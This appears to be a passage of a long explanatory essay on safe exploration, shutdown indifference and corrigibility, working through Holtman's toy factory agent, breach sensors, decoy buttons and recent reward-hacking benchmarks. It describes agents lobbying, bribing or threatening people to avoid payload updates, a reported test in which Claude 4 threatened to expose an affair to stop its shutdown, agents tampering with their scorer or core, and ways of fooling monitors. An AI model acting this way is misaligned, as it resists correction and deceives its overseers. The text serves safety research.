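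Here too, the guarantee concerns the average cost of an episode, and somebody resets the car between episodes. Keeping a vase whole in somebody's home involves two problems that Wendl and colleagues name as open: constraints on particular states, and learning from one continuous run without resets.

### Expanding a safe zone

To guarantee that the vase never breaks, the agent needs to know something about every possible outcome, including unlikely ones. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, start from a model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The set may be large, but it must contain the true next state. They consider safe exploration "almost impossible" without any model, because the agent could then discover dangers only by running into them.

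Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) first computes the largest safe zone that the model allows, which is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone must satisfy the constraint, and every next state possible under the model must also have an action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore always continue safely. The agent tries every pair in the zone and records what happens, which makes the model more precise and may enlarge the zone. It repeats this until neither the model nor the zone changes.

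Yang and colleagues prove that the agent can expand the zone only by inferring what will happen outside it from what happened inside. They base this inference on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes slightly.

Suppose a vase stands 4 cm from the edge of a table. A robot can push it with forces of 1, 1.5, 2 and so on, and puts it back after each push. The vase moves 2 cm per unit of force, but the robot knows only that a force of 1 moves it 2 cm, and that each extra unit moves it at most 3 cm further. A force of 1.5 can then move the vase at most 3.5 cm, so the robot can safely try it. It sees the vase move 3 cm. A force of 2 could then move it as far as 4.5 cm, so the robot doesn't try it.

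If the designers had assumed 5 cm per unit of force instead of 3, the robot would never have tried a force of 1.5. If they had assumed 1 cm, it would have treated a force of 2.5 as safe and pushed the vase off the table.

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on a simulated object that moves along a line and can change its speed by up to 2 units per step. Its position must stay between −20 and 20, and its speed between −15 and 15. The initial model included as possible every state within a distance of 2 from the true next state. They also gave the agent exact knowledge of a small region around the centre. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73.

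| Radius of the exactly known region (states, actions) | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (a single point) | 1.73 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 1, 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0.44% |
| 2, 1 | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 5, 2 | 1.73 | 5 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2, 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The agent never violated the constraint, but with slightly less knowledge it could get stuck close to where it started. On a pendulum, it found only about 52 per cent of the safe zone. On a simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, it found 95.78 per cent without an exactly known region.

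This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as the world has no randomness, the starting model contains the truth, and the assumed Lipschitz constant isn't too low. The practical version works only for a finite number of states and actions, and its running time can grow with the cube of that number, so it isn't yet suitable for complicated robots.

### Blocking unsafe actions

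Designers can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and put a checker between the agent and its motors. Researchers call this shielding, or a safety filter. The checker examines each action the policy proposes. If the action would take the robot out of the safe zone, the checker replaces it with a safe one, often the one closest to the original. Otherwise, the robot carries out the action as proposed.

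Kushwaha and colleagues describe applications where even one violation is unacceptable. A robot arm may suffer permanent damage if it exceeds its torque limit once, and a car has to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles at all times.

The checker has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose the object from SEE's first test is at position 10, moving at speed 6 towards the edge at position 20. Even if it brakes as hard as possible, its next three positions will be 16, 20 and 22. It is still ten units from the edge, but no action can keep it from going past. The checker therefore has to stop the object from getting into this situation.

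A shield doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Even a Q-learning agent with random initial Q-values can avoid breaking the vase on its first move if the shield blocks every dangerous action. But the shield needs a model of what actions do. If that model treats a polished table as rough, the shield may approve a push that sends the vase over the edge.

The checker also needs accurate information about the current state. If the robot's camera doesn't detect a glass vase, the checker will evaluate the action as if the vase weren't there, even if its model of how vases fall is perfect.

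"The robot never carries out an action that the checker rejects" is an internal property. It can hold exactly from the moment the robot is switched on, and engineers can confirm it from the program. "The vase never breaks" follows from it only if the model and the perception are good enough, though they don't have to be exact. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong model can still keep the agent safe if its errors always make actions look more dangerous than they are. But checkers designed this way often leave the agent very little room to act.

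### Agents that have to try everything

The methods so far restrict what the agent tries. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that without such restrictions, an agent that must find the best policy in any possible world will almost surely end up destroyed or incapacitated.

They consider agents that run forever without resets and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Values are scaled so that the highest possible value is also 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after a history h, and Vπ(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

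V*(h) − Vπ(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any precision.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1, so the agent can't secure nearly perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some point on, the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

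The agent can't rule out worlds that look just like the real one but contain a hidden paradise. For example, smashing a vase might bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to try smashing one, and because the paradise might open only later, it has to keep trying forever. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to make such attempts, which in the real world means losing a lot of its other abilities too.

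The definition of optimality doesn't prevent this outcome. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy could do better there.

The theorem doesn't contradict the results on safe learning, because those agents need to do well only in a much narrower class of environments and compete only with the best policy that respects the constraints. Much of the other theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which is false in any room with a breakable vase.

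### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

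Mentee's guarantees cover its behavior in the limit, so they don't protect the vase on the first day. When Mentee doesn't hand over control, it acts on its current beliefs, which may be wrong.

Delegative reinforcement learning uses a different rule, as a commenter explains under the online post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. The agent can hand any decision to an advisor, and does so when it isn't sure that an action is safe. It acts alone only if it is sufficiently confident that the advisor might have done the same. In the doorway, the robot would ask first. If the advisor turned right, the robot could then turn right by itself in similar rooms.

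The basic version assumes that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its expected utility gets close to the best possible. A later version allows the advisor a small chance of causing irreversible harm. But if the advisor can't tell the rooms apart either, the two-room argument applies to the robot and the advisor together.

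### How much must someone know in advance?

The two rooms confirm Holtman's claim that learning agents typically can't guarantee that they'll avoid side effects, at least for an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge. Holtman's reason is that the agent's knowledge is imperfect, but that doesn't by itself make a guarantee impossible. In one of SEE's tests, the agent started with exact knowledge of only a small region. Everywhere else, its model allowed any next state within a distance of 10 from the true one. This knowledge was very incomplete but contained no errors, and the agent still found the entire safe zone without a violation.

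The correct knowledge that someone must supply before the agent is switched on can therefore be much less than a complete model, and a single safe policy may be enough. However, the guarantees that rely on a safe policy and allow for randomness are weaker than perfect reliability, because they limit an average cost and have a small probability of failing. Holtman's "typically" is justified, because designers of agents for unfamiliar places will often have neither a tested policy nor a model they can trust.

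The supplied knowledge is also specific to one place. If the robot moves to another building, the safe route may lead straight into a vase, so someone has to check the route again, which S2 doesn't require.

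## A person walking to the terminal

Designers can detect and penalize force against people, just as they can a broken vase. In Holtman's example, the agent uses one of its mobile robots to restrain someone walking to the input terminal. A sensor could detect this, but the agent has many other ways to keep people from changing its payload. Indifference works against all of them, but only if the agent's sole motive is to control the signal.

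### A camera on the way to the terminal

Holtman imagines a system that analyses video and reports whether a robot is restraining a human. The agent loses points whenever the system reports restraint. As with the vase, the penalty deters the agent only if it is large enough and the agent predicts the restraint.

In the car factory, the agent without the balancing term earns 310 if the people switch it to electric cars after step 6. If its robots could hold people back for the rest of the run without reducing production, it would earn 500, a gain of 190. A penalty of 1,000 makes this a bad plan. But with a lobbying power of 1, the agent can still lobby 19 times without the camera detecting anything. It then earns 462, which preserves 152 points of the 190-point gain.

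The agent could lobby by persuading people that petrol cars are cleaner than they are, asking for one more study to delay the decision, or bribing the person who has the password for the terminal. It could even threaten someone without using a robot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which the language model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut Claude down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, but a camera in the office would only have shown someone reading a message.

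The penalty can also give the agent an unwanted incentive to make people walk to the terminal less often. Suppose that on each walk there is a 1 per cent chance that a robot will block the person by accident. With a penalty of 1,000, each walk lowers the agent's score by 10 points on average. The balancing term doesn't cancel this, because the loss comes from people in the corridor and not from the signal.

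### Why Holtman rules out a manipulation sensor

A sensor for manipulation in general would close these gaps. Holtman argues that nobody can build one, because it isn't feasible to define unwanted manipulation without leaving loopholes. He doesn't prove this, but other researchers' attempts at a definition support his claim.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers actions that make programmers less likely to press a shutdown button and that set back the agent's normal goals to some extent. Lobbying in the factory fits this description, but so does taking extra care that a new helper agent obeys shutdown commands, if this reassures the programmers. The description also misses many manipulative actions.

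It is sometimes acceptable for an agent to influence the decision to shut it down. Many definitions of the shutdown problem require that the agent not cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. If a sensor reported every influence on people, the agent would be penalized for such a warning too. Distinguishing a warning from manipulation would require information about whether the agent's statements are true, what the agent has left out, and what people would have decided without those statements.

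Designers could look at the result instead. One condition in Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability is that people ask for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. An agent that satisfies the whole definition can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or silence. But it can influence people's moods, preferences, and instructions about other things. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the overall effect is good for them, they have no reason to shut it down.

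Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties. An agent with the wrong goals benefits if its programmers believe its goals are right. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to search for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

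An indifferent agent has no reason to search for ways to keep its payload. In the original factory, the agent with the balancing term gains nothing by persuading, delaying, bribing or restraining people, so its designers didn't have to think of these methods beforehand.

### A factory that people may attack

However, people's use of the terminal can matter to the agent for reasons other than the signal. Holtman shows this by adding a rule to the factory. If people send the electric payload but the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken. After three such steps, they attack the factory and destroy its machines for making petrol cars, but leave those for electric cars intact. The agent can lobby to delay the attack, just as it can lobby to delay the update.

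The attack never happens, because the agent with the balancing term switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But this agent still lobbies to delay the update when its lobbying power L is between 0.4 and 0.8. It doesn't lobby when L is 0.3 or less, or 1 or more.

This is due to Vₚ, the part of the balancing term that measures how much the situation is worth to an agent that keeps the petrol payload forever. To calculate it after an update, the agent imagines a future in which it ignores the update. In the original factory, the imagined agent made petrol cars for 19 more steps, worth 380 without discounting. Now people attack after three of those steps, and the imagined agent can then make only electric cars, which are worth half as much under the petrol payload. Without lobbying, Vₚ falls to 3 × 20 + 16 × 10 = 220.

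The agent's total is what it has earned before the update plus Vₚ, so it is now 120 + 220 = 340. If the update came one step later, the imagined attack would also come one step later, and the total would be 140 + 210 = 350. The agent would gain 10 points from the delay, so it has a reason to lobby for it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on L, because the imagined agent can also lobby after the update. The calculations below discount all amounts to their value at the start, using a factor of 0.9, as in Holtman's earlier simulations.

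- **L = 0.3:** If the agent lobbies only after the imagined update, it can make petrol cars for 11 steps before the attack. To get a twelfth, it would have to start lobbying before the update. The extra step is worth 3.14, but the three extra rounds of lobbying cost 3.19, so the agent doesn't lobby early.
- **L = 0.4:** Starting early can extend petrol production from 11 steps to 13. The two extra steps are worth 5.96 and the five extra rounds of lobbying cost 4.88. The agent therefore lobbies from step 5, and the people send the update after step 8 instead of step 6.
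- **L = 0.8:** Constant lobbying after the update can stretch the three steps before the attack to 15. The attack would then come after step 21, so the agent lobbies a little beforehand to protect the last four steps.
- **L = 1:** Each round of lobbying delays the attack by a full step. The imagined agent can therefore hold people off for the rest of the run, even if it starts after the update. Lobbying earlier would only bring the cost forward.

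In the last case, the real agent never does the lobbying it had planned for after the update, because by then it has the electric payload. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But whether it disappears depends on the rules of the toy world. If lobbying stopped working once people had used the terminal, an agent with a power of 1 would lobby at step 6, because it would lose 1.18 by lobbying and gain 3.87 from a later attack.

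S2 holds in all of these cases. The agent would lobby just as much if someone had cut the cable between the terminal and the compute core, because it is trying to delay the attack. In the online post *New paper*, Holtman explains that people's use of the terminal may be correlated with other events the agent does care about. A reader raised the same problem, suggesting that people who see a terminal do nothing will try to fix the robot. Holtman replied that this incentive doesn't come from machine learning, since it also exists in agents that have nothing left to learn.

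A world predicate doesn't solve this problem. "People are attacking the factory" is easy to detect, but penalizing the agent for it would give the agent even more reason to delay the update. Designers could penalize lobbying directly in the toy world, where it is a separate action, but in the real world they would need the manipulation sensor that Holtman says nobody can build.

In the paper on counterfactual planning, Holtman considers editing the agent's planning world so that the people in it have powerful weapons. This would make the agent less willing to start a fight, but he warns that it might make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. It may be better to leave some of people's real weapons out of the planning world.

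### Threats and bribes

An agent may also coerce people to get their help with its task. In Holtman's example, a paperclip-making agent has a stop button that does nothing in its planning world. The agent considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make more paperclips. People in the planning world behave like real people, so they may try to press the button instead of giving in. The agent therefore predicts that the threat will work better if it first blocks access to the button.

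Indifference doesn't prevent the agent from blocking people's access to the button, because the agent gains from the extra paperclips. If it predicts that people will always reach the button before it can block them, it has no reason to try. If it has a good chance of getting there first, threatening people may be its best plan. The plan's expected reward might exceed the built-in ceiling, which would stop the agent before it took the first step. Otherwise the agent has become unsafe. Holtman advises the agent's overseers to watch for attempts to block the button.

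The camera can detect a robot holding someone back, whatever the agent's motive, and a sensor on the door could detect that people can't get to the button. Large enough penalties would give the agent a reason to leave the way clear. But the threat itself consists of words, and the agent might still make it if it expects enough people to give in.

Someone could also bribe the agent. In the earlier paper, Holtman simulates a visitor who offers the agent new petrol cars if it removes its own balancing term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. It then starts to lobby, because it no longer gets compensation for the update. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent then refuses 5,004 cars but still accepts 5,006. The penalty also exposes the agent to blackmail. If someone threatens to change the reward function unless the agent hands over two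 cars, it will comply even if the threat isn't very credible.

### The terminal as a source of spare parts

Since S2 covers only the signal, the agent could use the terminal's parts to repair broken sensors, or turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. The agent plans as if its payload will never change, so it sees no disadvantage in losing the terminal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* has a similar example in which an agent gains slightly by reusing the resources of its shutdown button. In that example, nothing people can do brings them a positive reward.

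Holtman's solution is to make the terminal a poor source of materials. Designers can put it far from the factory and keep a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal nearby. Suppose the agent needs a part, and getting it from the terminal would mean making three fewer cars, while getting it from a nearby store would mean making one fewer. The agent will go to the store as long as the store has the part. The agent's learning system has to recognize these facts, so Holtman suggests designing the measures to make their purpose clear.

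A world predicate works quite well for this problem. "The terminal is in one piece" refers to a single object in a known place, and designers can put sensors around it to detect intruders. A penalty for damaging the terminal can then outweigh the value of its parts. As with the vase, the penalty protects the terminal only if the agent can predict the damage and doesn't find a way around the sensors.

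### Agents without a stop button

The agent might also build other agents, called sub-agents, that people can't stop. Soares and colleagues require an agent to build only sub-agents that obey shutdown commands too, but indifference doesn't ensure this. Holtman simulates a factory where the agent can add a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a sub-agent. It can build a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that doesn't, and both cost the same. An agent with only the balancing term has no preference between them.

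The penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars solves this particular case. If the second line can't be stopped, it will make 10 petrol cars in every step after the update, which loses 20 points under the electric payload. The main line earns only 10, so the factory loses 10 points per step overall. This would trigger the penalty, so the agent builds the sub-agent that obeys the stop signal.

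Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of its compensation. The agent then has a small stake in what happens after the update, so it avoids the unstoppable sub-agent, but it also starts lobbying again. Carey and Everitt write that causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for both possible instructions, is another way to discourage unstoppable sub-agents.

The penalty in Holtman's factory fails if the sub-agent makes only engines, because the payload counts only finished cars. Designers could instead penalize the existence of any sub-agent that people can't stop, but they would have to define what counts as a sub-agent of this agent and what it means to stop one. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidizes, whose members build engines for its cars. If someone presses the stop button, the agent can end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether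 it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting a new one with their own money.

The ceiling on expected reward solves part of the problem, because it counts what the agent and its sub-agents can achieve together. If the agent expects a sub-agent to push the total over the ceiling, it stops before finishing the sub-agent. But if the total passes the ceiling only after the sub-agent has started, the agent stops but the sub-agent continues.

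Holtman expects agents to usually prefer sub-agents they can control, since they may later need to give those sub-agents new tasks. Society could strengthen this preference by making components with a built-in stop function the cheapest on the market. But in some competitive situations, an agent can gain an advantage by creating a sub-agent that nobody can stop. Holtman regards the general problem as unsolved.

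### What each method covers

Designers can use both methods together by putting the penalties in the payload. The table shows what each method contributes.

| What the agent might do | Penalty for a world predicate | Indifference to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain someone to prevent an update | Deters it if the agent predicts the restraint | Removes the motive |
| Persuade, delay or bribe people to prevent an update | No reliable sensor | Removes the motive |
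| Delay an update to postpone an attack | No reliable sensor for lobbying; a penalty for the attack makes it worse | No |
| Threaten people to get help with its task | Can deter it from blocking the button, but not from making the threat | No |
| Accept a bribe to remove its balancing term | Raises the price | No |
| Use the terminal for spare parts | Deters it if the agent predicts the damage and can't fool the sensors | No |
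| Build sub-agents that people can't stop | Covers only the kinds of harm that designers have specified | No |

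## Guarding the computer that runs the agent

An agent might damage the compute core as well as the terminal. S2, the agent's indifference to who controls the terminal's signals, is a property of the rule that the core runs. If a robot damages the core, the factory may end up with a different rule, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

### What the proof takes for granted

S2 holds in every environment that fits the model, but the core isn't part of that environment. The agent's actions can change people, robots and even the terminal, but nothing in the model can change how the core computes the next action. Holtman calls the core in the model a "Platonic" entity because it is a mathematical object that can't break. A real core is a computer in a building, so it can lose power, catch fire or have its software altered.

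Whether the machine in the factory has the property Holtman proved for the design therefore depends on the world predicate "the core is undamaged and runs the original program". Engineers can check this predicate just before they switch the machine on, but it has to stay true afterwards, and the agent itself might make it false.

To protect against loss of power, Holtman proposes a backup supply for the core and for the sensors and actuators that matter for safety, large enough to complete a safe shutdown. If the agent redesigns the factory's equipment, someone has to keep the shutdown procedure up to date. Deliberate damage is harder to guard against, because the agent may gain from it.

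### Why an agent would attack its own core

In the paper on counterfactual planning, Holtman explains this with an agent that makes paperclips. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the number to an input register, a small piece of memory in the core. The agent's reward is the number in the register. The agent can raise its reward by making more paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by sending a robot to the core to write a higher number into the register. The last option is the most dangerous because the agent has no reason to be careful with the rest of the core, so the robot might wreck the stop button's software on its way to the register.

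S2 doesn't remove this incentive, because the paperclip count doesn't come from the terminal. Having the agent judge the future by its current payload doesn't remove it either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result that self-modification is harmless if an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting its payload, because the old payload would score the outcome. But the old payload also reads the register, and it would score a false number there as if it were true.

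If the register could hold an astronomically large number, the agent would find tampering attractive even with a 1 per cent chance of success. The ceiling on expected reward would stop the agent once it found such a plan, but Holtman also wants to make the plan less attractive. He therefore limits the reward per step to M, a high estimate of how many paperclips the agent could ever make in one step. In his example, M is 5000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest total reward that tampering could bring is

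B = M + γM + γ²M + … = 5000/(1 − 0.99) = 500,000.

In some cases this limit is enough to make tampering a bad plan, because the robot can't make paperclips while it is tampering. Holtman sets the car factory's limit at twice the production he expects over the next few months. If the paperclip agent's limit is also twice its production, it gets 250,000 without tampering, and tampering can add at most another 250,000.

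### Five metres of empty space

The rest of the protection is physical. Holtman puts the core in its own building, some distance from the factory, with about five metres of mostly empty space on every side. Breach sensors on the surface of the core monitor this zone. If an object enters, they alert people and send a signal to the core. Encryption protects the data on its way to the core. During a breach, the agent is not allowed to take random exploratory actions.

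The breach signal triggers a penalty term in the payload:

R = min(M, count) − β · B · breach.

Here "breach" is 1 in any step when the sensors report an object and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is above 1, the penalty for a single reported step exceeds anything the agent could ever gain by tampering. But β has to be much larger than 1 to deter an agent that expects to escape detection.

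Suppose the agent has a plan with a 99 per cent chance of going undetected. With Holtman's value of β = 200, the penalty for a breach that the sensors report for one step is 200B, or 100 million. The expected penalty is 1 per cent of that, or 2B (1 million). This is twice the most the agent could gain by tampering, so it has no incentive to try.

The design thus uses a penalty for a world predicate, "something is within five metres of the core", to preserve an internal property. Like the penalty for breaking a vase, it works only if the agent predicts that it will incur the penalty. (If the agent's learning system concludes that physical attacks can't affect the core at all, the agent has no reason to attack it in the first place.)

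### A robot with pink polka dots

Holtman illustrates the danger with a thought experiment. The agent in the car factory considers painting pink polka dots on a robot and driving it into the core building to tamper with the core and raise the car count. The agent has no record of how the breach sensors react to a spotted robot, so its learning system extrapolates from similar cases and badly misestimates the chance of triggering the penalty as 0.027 per cent per step.

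The agent carries out the plan. The robot enters the building at step 8, and the radar detects it. The detection should correct the estimate, but Holtman assumes that the learning system adjusts too slowly. From step 15, the core's software is corrupted and S2 no longer holds. At step 20, signals from the corrupted core make the factory explode, killing several people.

Holtman doesn't specify β for this example, and neither paper combines the polka dots with the penalty of 200B. Putting the two together gives an expected penalty of

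0.00027 × 200B = 0.054B

per step, or 27,000. The robot spends seven steps in the building before the software fails, which the agent expects to cost 189,000. Tampering could gain it up to 250,000 more than honest work. Ignoring discounting and lost production, the plan therefore looks worthwhile, and would do so for any visit of up to nine steps. In fact the sensors report the robot, and if they do so throughout the seven steps, the penalty is 700 million.

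The decision rule worked as designed up to step 15. The penalty was correct, but the rule multiplied it by the wrong probability, and as a result the machine no longer runs the rule.

Holtman considers such a chain of errors unlikely. A learning system good enough to sell should make better predictions, and predicting that radar will detect a robot looks easy compared with what a self-driving car has to predict. But this means that S2 is protected only with some probability, even though S2 itself is exact.

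### Why the penalty can't be enormous

A larger β would prevent this particular mistake. β would have to be above about 1,850 to deter even a one-step visit by the spotted robot, and above 50,000 if the agent put the chance of detection at 0.001 per cent per step.

However, the penalty applies no matter who or what enters the zone. Suppose a passer-by has a one-in-a-million chance of wandering into the building in each step. With β = 200, the average penalty is 100 paperclips per step, which gives the agent a modest reason to keep the door locked. With β = 100,000, the average penalty is 50,000 per step, ten times the most the agent can earn. It would then give up all production to make the building safer.

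Holtman warns that a huge penalty would make a capable agent spend all its resources on protecting the core from natural disasters and possible attackers. The agent would then be economically useless, and it could endanger people who never meant to attack. S2 does not protect them, because it covers only the terminal's signals.

### The decoy button

A clever agent might also find a real flaw in the breach sensors and correctly predict that it can enter unnoticed. To catch such an agent before it reaches the core, Holtman proposes a decoy button in its own zone, with the same kind of sensors. In the paper on counterfactual planning, Holtman gives the agent a reward H, which is larger than B, for pressing this button. The penalty for a breach around the button is larger than H but smaller than the penalty around the core.

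For example, H could be 600,000 and the penalty at the button 10 million, while the penalty at the core stays at 100 million. An agent that can't fool the sensors leaves the button alone, because the penalty is far larger than H. An agent that can fool them with certainty expects 600,000 from the button and at most 500,000 from the core. If the trick fails 1 per cent of the time, the button still brings 500,000 on average, but attacking the core loses at least 500,000 on average. The agent has limited resources, so it goes to the button first.

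Pressing the button shuts the agent down, and people can then look for the flaw in the sensors. The agent doesn't try to disable this mechanism beforehand, because the world it plans in doesn't include the shutdown.

The decoy could also catch the spotted robot if the agent makes the same mistake about the sensors around the button. The agent would then expect a penalty of only 2,700 per step there, so it would press the button before it went near the core. But if the learning system is wrong only about the core building, the decoy doesn't help.

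Holtman also suggests monitoring the agent's plans. A safety system could add up the predicted probabilities of a breach or a press of the button over several hundred future steps, and alert people if the total gets too high. Developers now also use decoys in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model exploits a decoy, or honeypot, while working on difficult problems.

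### Fooling a sensor without touching it

The sensor that counts cars or paperclips can have its own safety zone, but the agent may be able to fool it from outside, for instance by staging fake scenes in front of it. Holtman has no sensor that would detect every such trick, so he relies on people to discover the trick and send a better payload through the terminal. An indifferent agent has no reason to hide the trick to prevent that update, but it may still have reason to hide it because people who discover a fake scene could clear it away.

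Recent experiments with language-model agents show a similar division between tampering with the measuring equipment and fooling it. The experiments can't confirm Holtman's formula, because these agents don't weigh an explicit breach penalty as his agent does, but they show how much guarding the equipment achieves.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents based on two open models improve machine-learning programs. The agents could edit the folder containing the code that computed their score, and they tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs. When the researchers took the score from a protected copy of the code, the tampering no longer worked, though the median running time rose by 25 to 31 per cent. In a separate test, a scripted attacker could still cheat in every run by reading the test data during training. To stop the attacker, the researchers had to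 block both tampering with the scoring and access to the test data.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks and counted several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scoring. Stricter checks and restricted access to files reduced the cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed. However, all 13 models, including two that hadn't cheated on the standard tasks, cheated more on harder versions.

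*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents can get misleadingly good scores without tampering with the scoring program. Seven agents predicted numbers in tables, and a program that they weren't allowed to edit scored the predictions. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could get a good score by looking up each entity's earlier numbers, but this method fails for new entities. Agents used such shortcuts in 57.1 per cent of all runs, and in 82.5 per cent of runs of this task. A warning against shortcuts reduced the overall rate by only about six percentage points. The scoring program was intact throughout, so a breach sensor around it would not have detected the shortcuts.

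Agents that rewrite their own software come closest to Holtman's worry about the core. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined published records from five systems whose agents edit the code that runs or scores them, or the workspace they use. They used a language model to look for edits that undermined the integrity of this process, such as replacing the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. The model found such edits in 18.3 to 84.6 per cent of iterations, depending on the system. In one system, the best final agent still contained an average of 5.2 of them. These rates are approximate, because in tests with planted edits the model missed about a quarter of the bad ones and flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

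Tampering can also keep an agent from learning its task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents that had to solve a gridworld puzzle. They learned to solve it in all 20 training runs without an action that reset their own reward, but in only 4 of 20 runs with one, even though near the end of training they used that action less often than they would have by acting at random.

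The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported results from the safety company Gray Swan, whose test covers tampering with the scorer and other forms of cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A low rate is good news if the test catches most cheating, but METR had warned in June that future models might show less cheating because they have learned to evade detection.

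### Choosing a safety factor

No formula determines whether five metres is enough or whether β should be 200. Holtman compares such choices to bridge building. Engineers simulate a bridge under many conditions and require the force on each steel part to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. The factor allows for variations in the steel, for which the manufacturer can supply good figures, and for future storms, earthquakes and traffic, which are harder to predict. It also allows for oscillations that wind and traffic can set off, which neither calculations nor simulations capture reliably.

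The risks in the factory differ in the same way. Engineers can simulate robots entering the core building, with and without polka dots, and use the results to choose the size of the zone. Holtman contrasts this with an agent that speeds up production and fails to predict that its changes will make the factory explode 20 minutes later. Nothing enters the zone, and S2 holds until the explosion. Engineers would find this risk harder to estimate, and harder still if the agent worked directly with people, who learn and react to it.

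Holtman expects engineers to handle what remains as they do in other fields, through what he calls a safety culture, meaning the written and unwritten rules a profession uses to make safety decisions when science alone can't settle them. These rules also reflect a society's values. People accept more deaths per kilometre from cars than from aeroplanes, for example. Holtman therefore thinks each industry will probably extend its own rules to decide whether and how to use AGI, instead of all industries adopting a single set.

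## An agent with five ranked objectives

Holtman's penalty for a breach has to be large enough to deter tampering but small enough to let the agent do its task. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University tries to avoid this balancing by ranking an agent's objectives, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to people first, followed by access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and finally the agent's task. The ranking is part of the decision rule, as Holtman's balancing term is, but most of the objectives concern the world, so the framework is an attempt to combine the two kinds of guarantee.

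### The off-switch game

Nayebi starts from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants what the person wants, but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which case it is, they will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because the person's decision gives it information.

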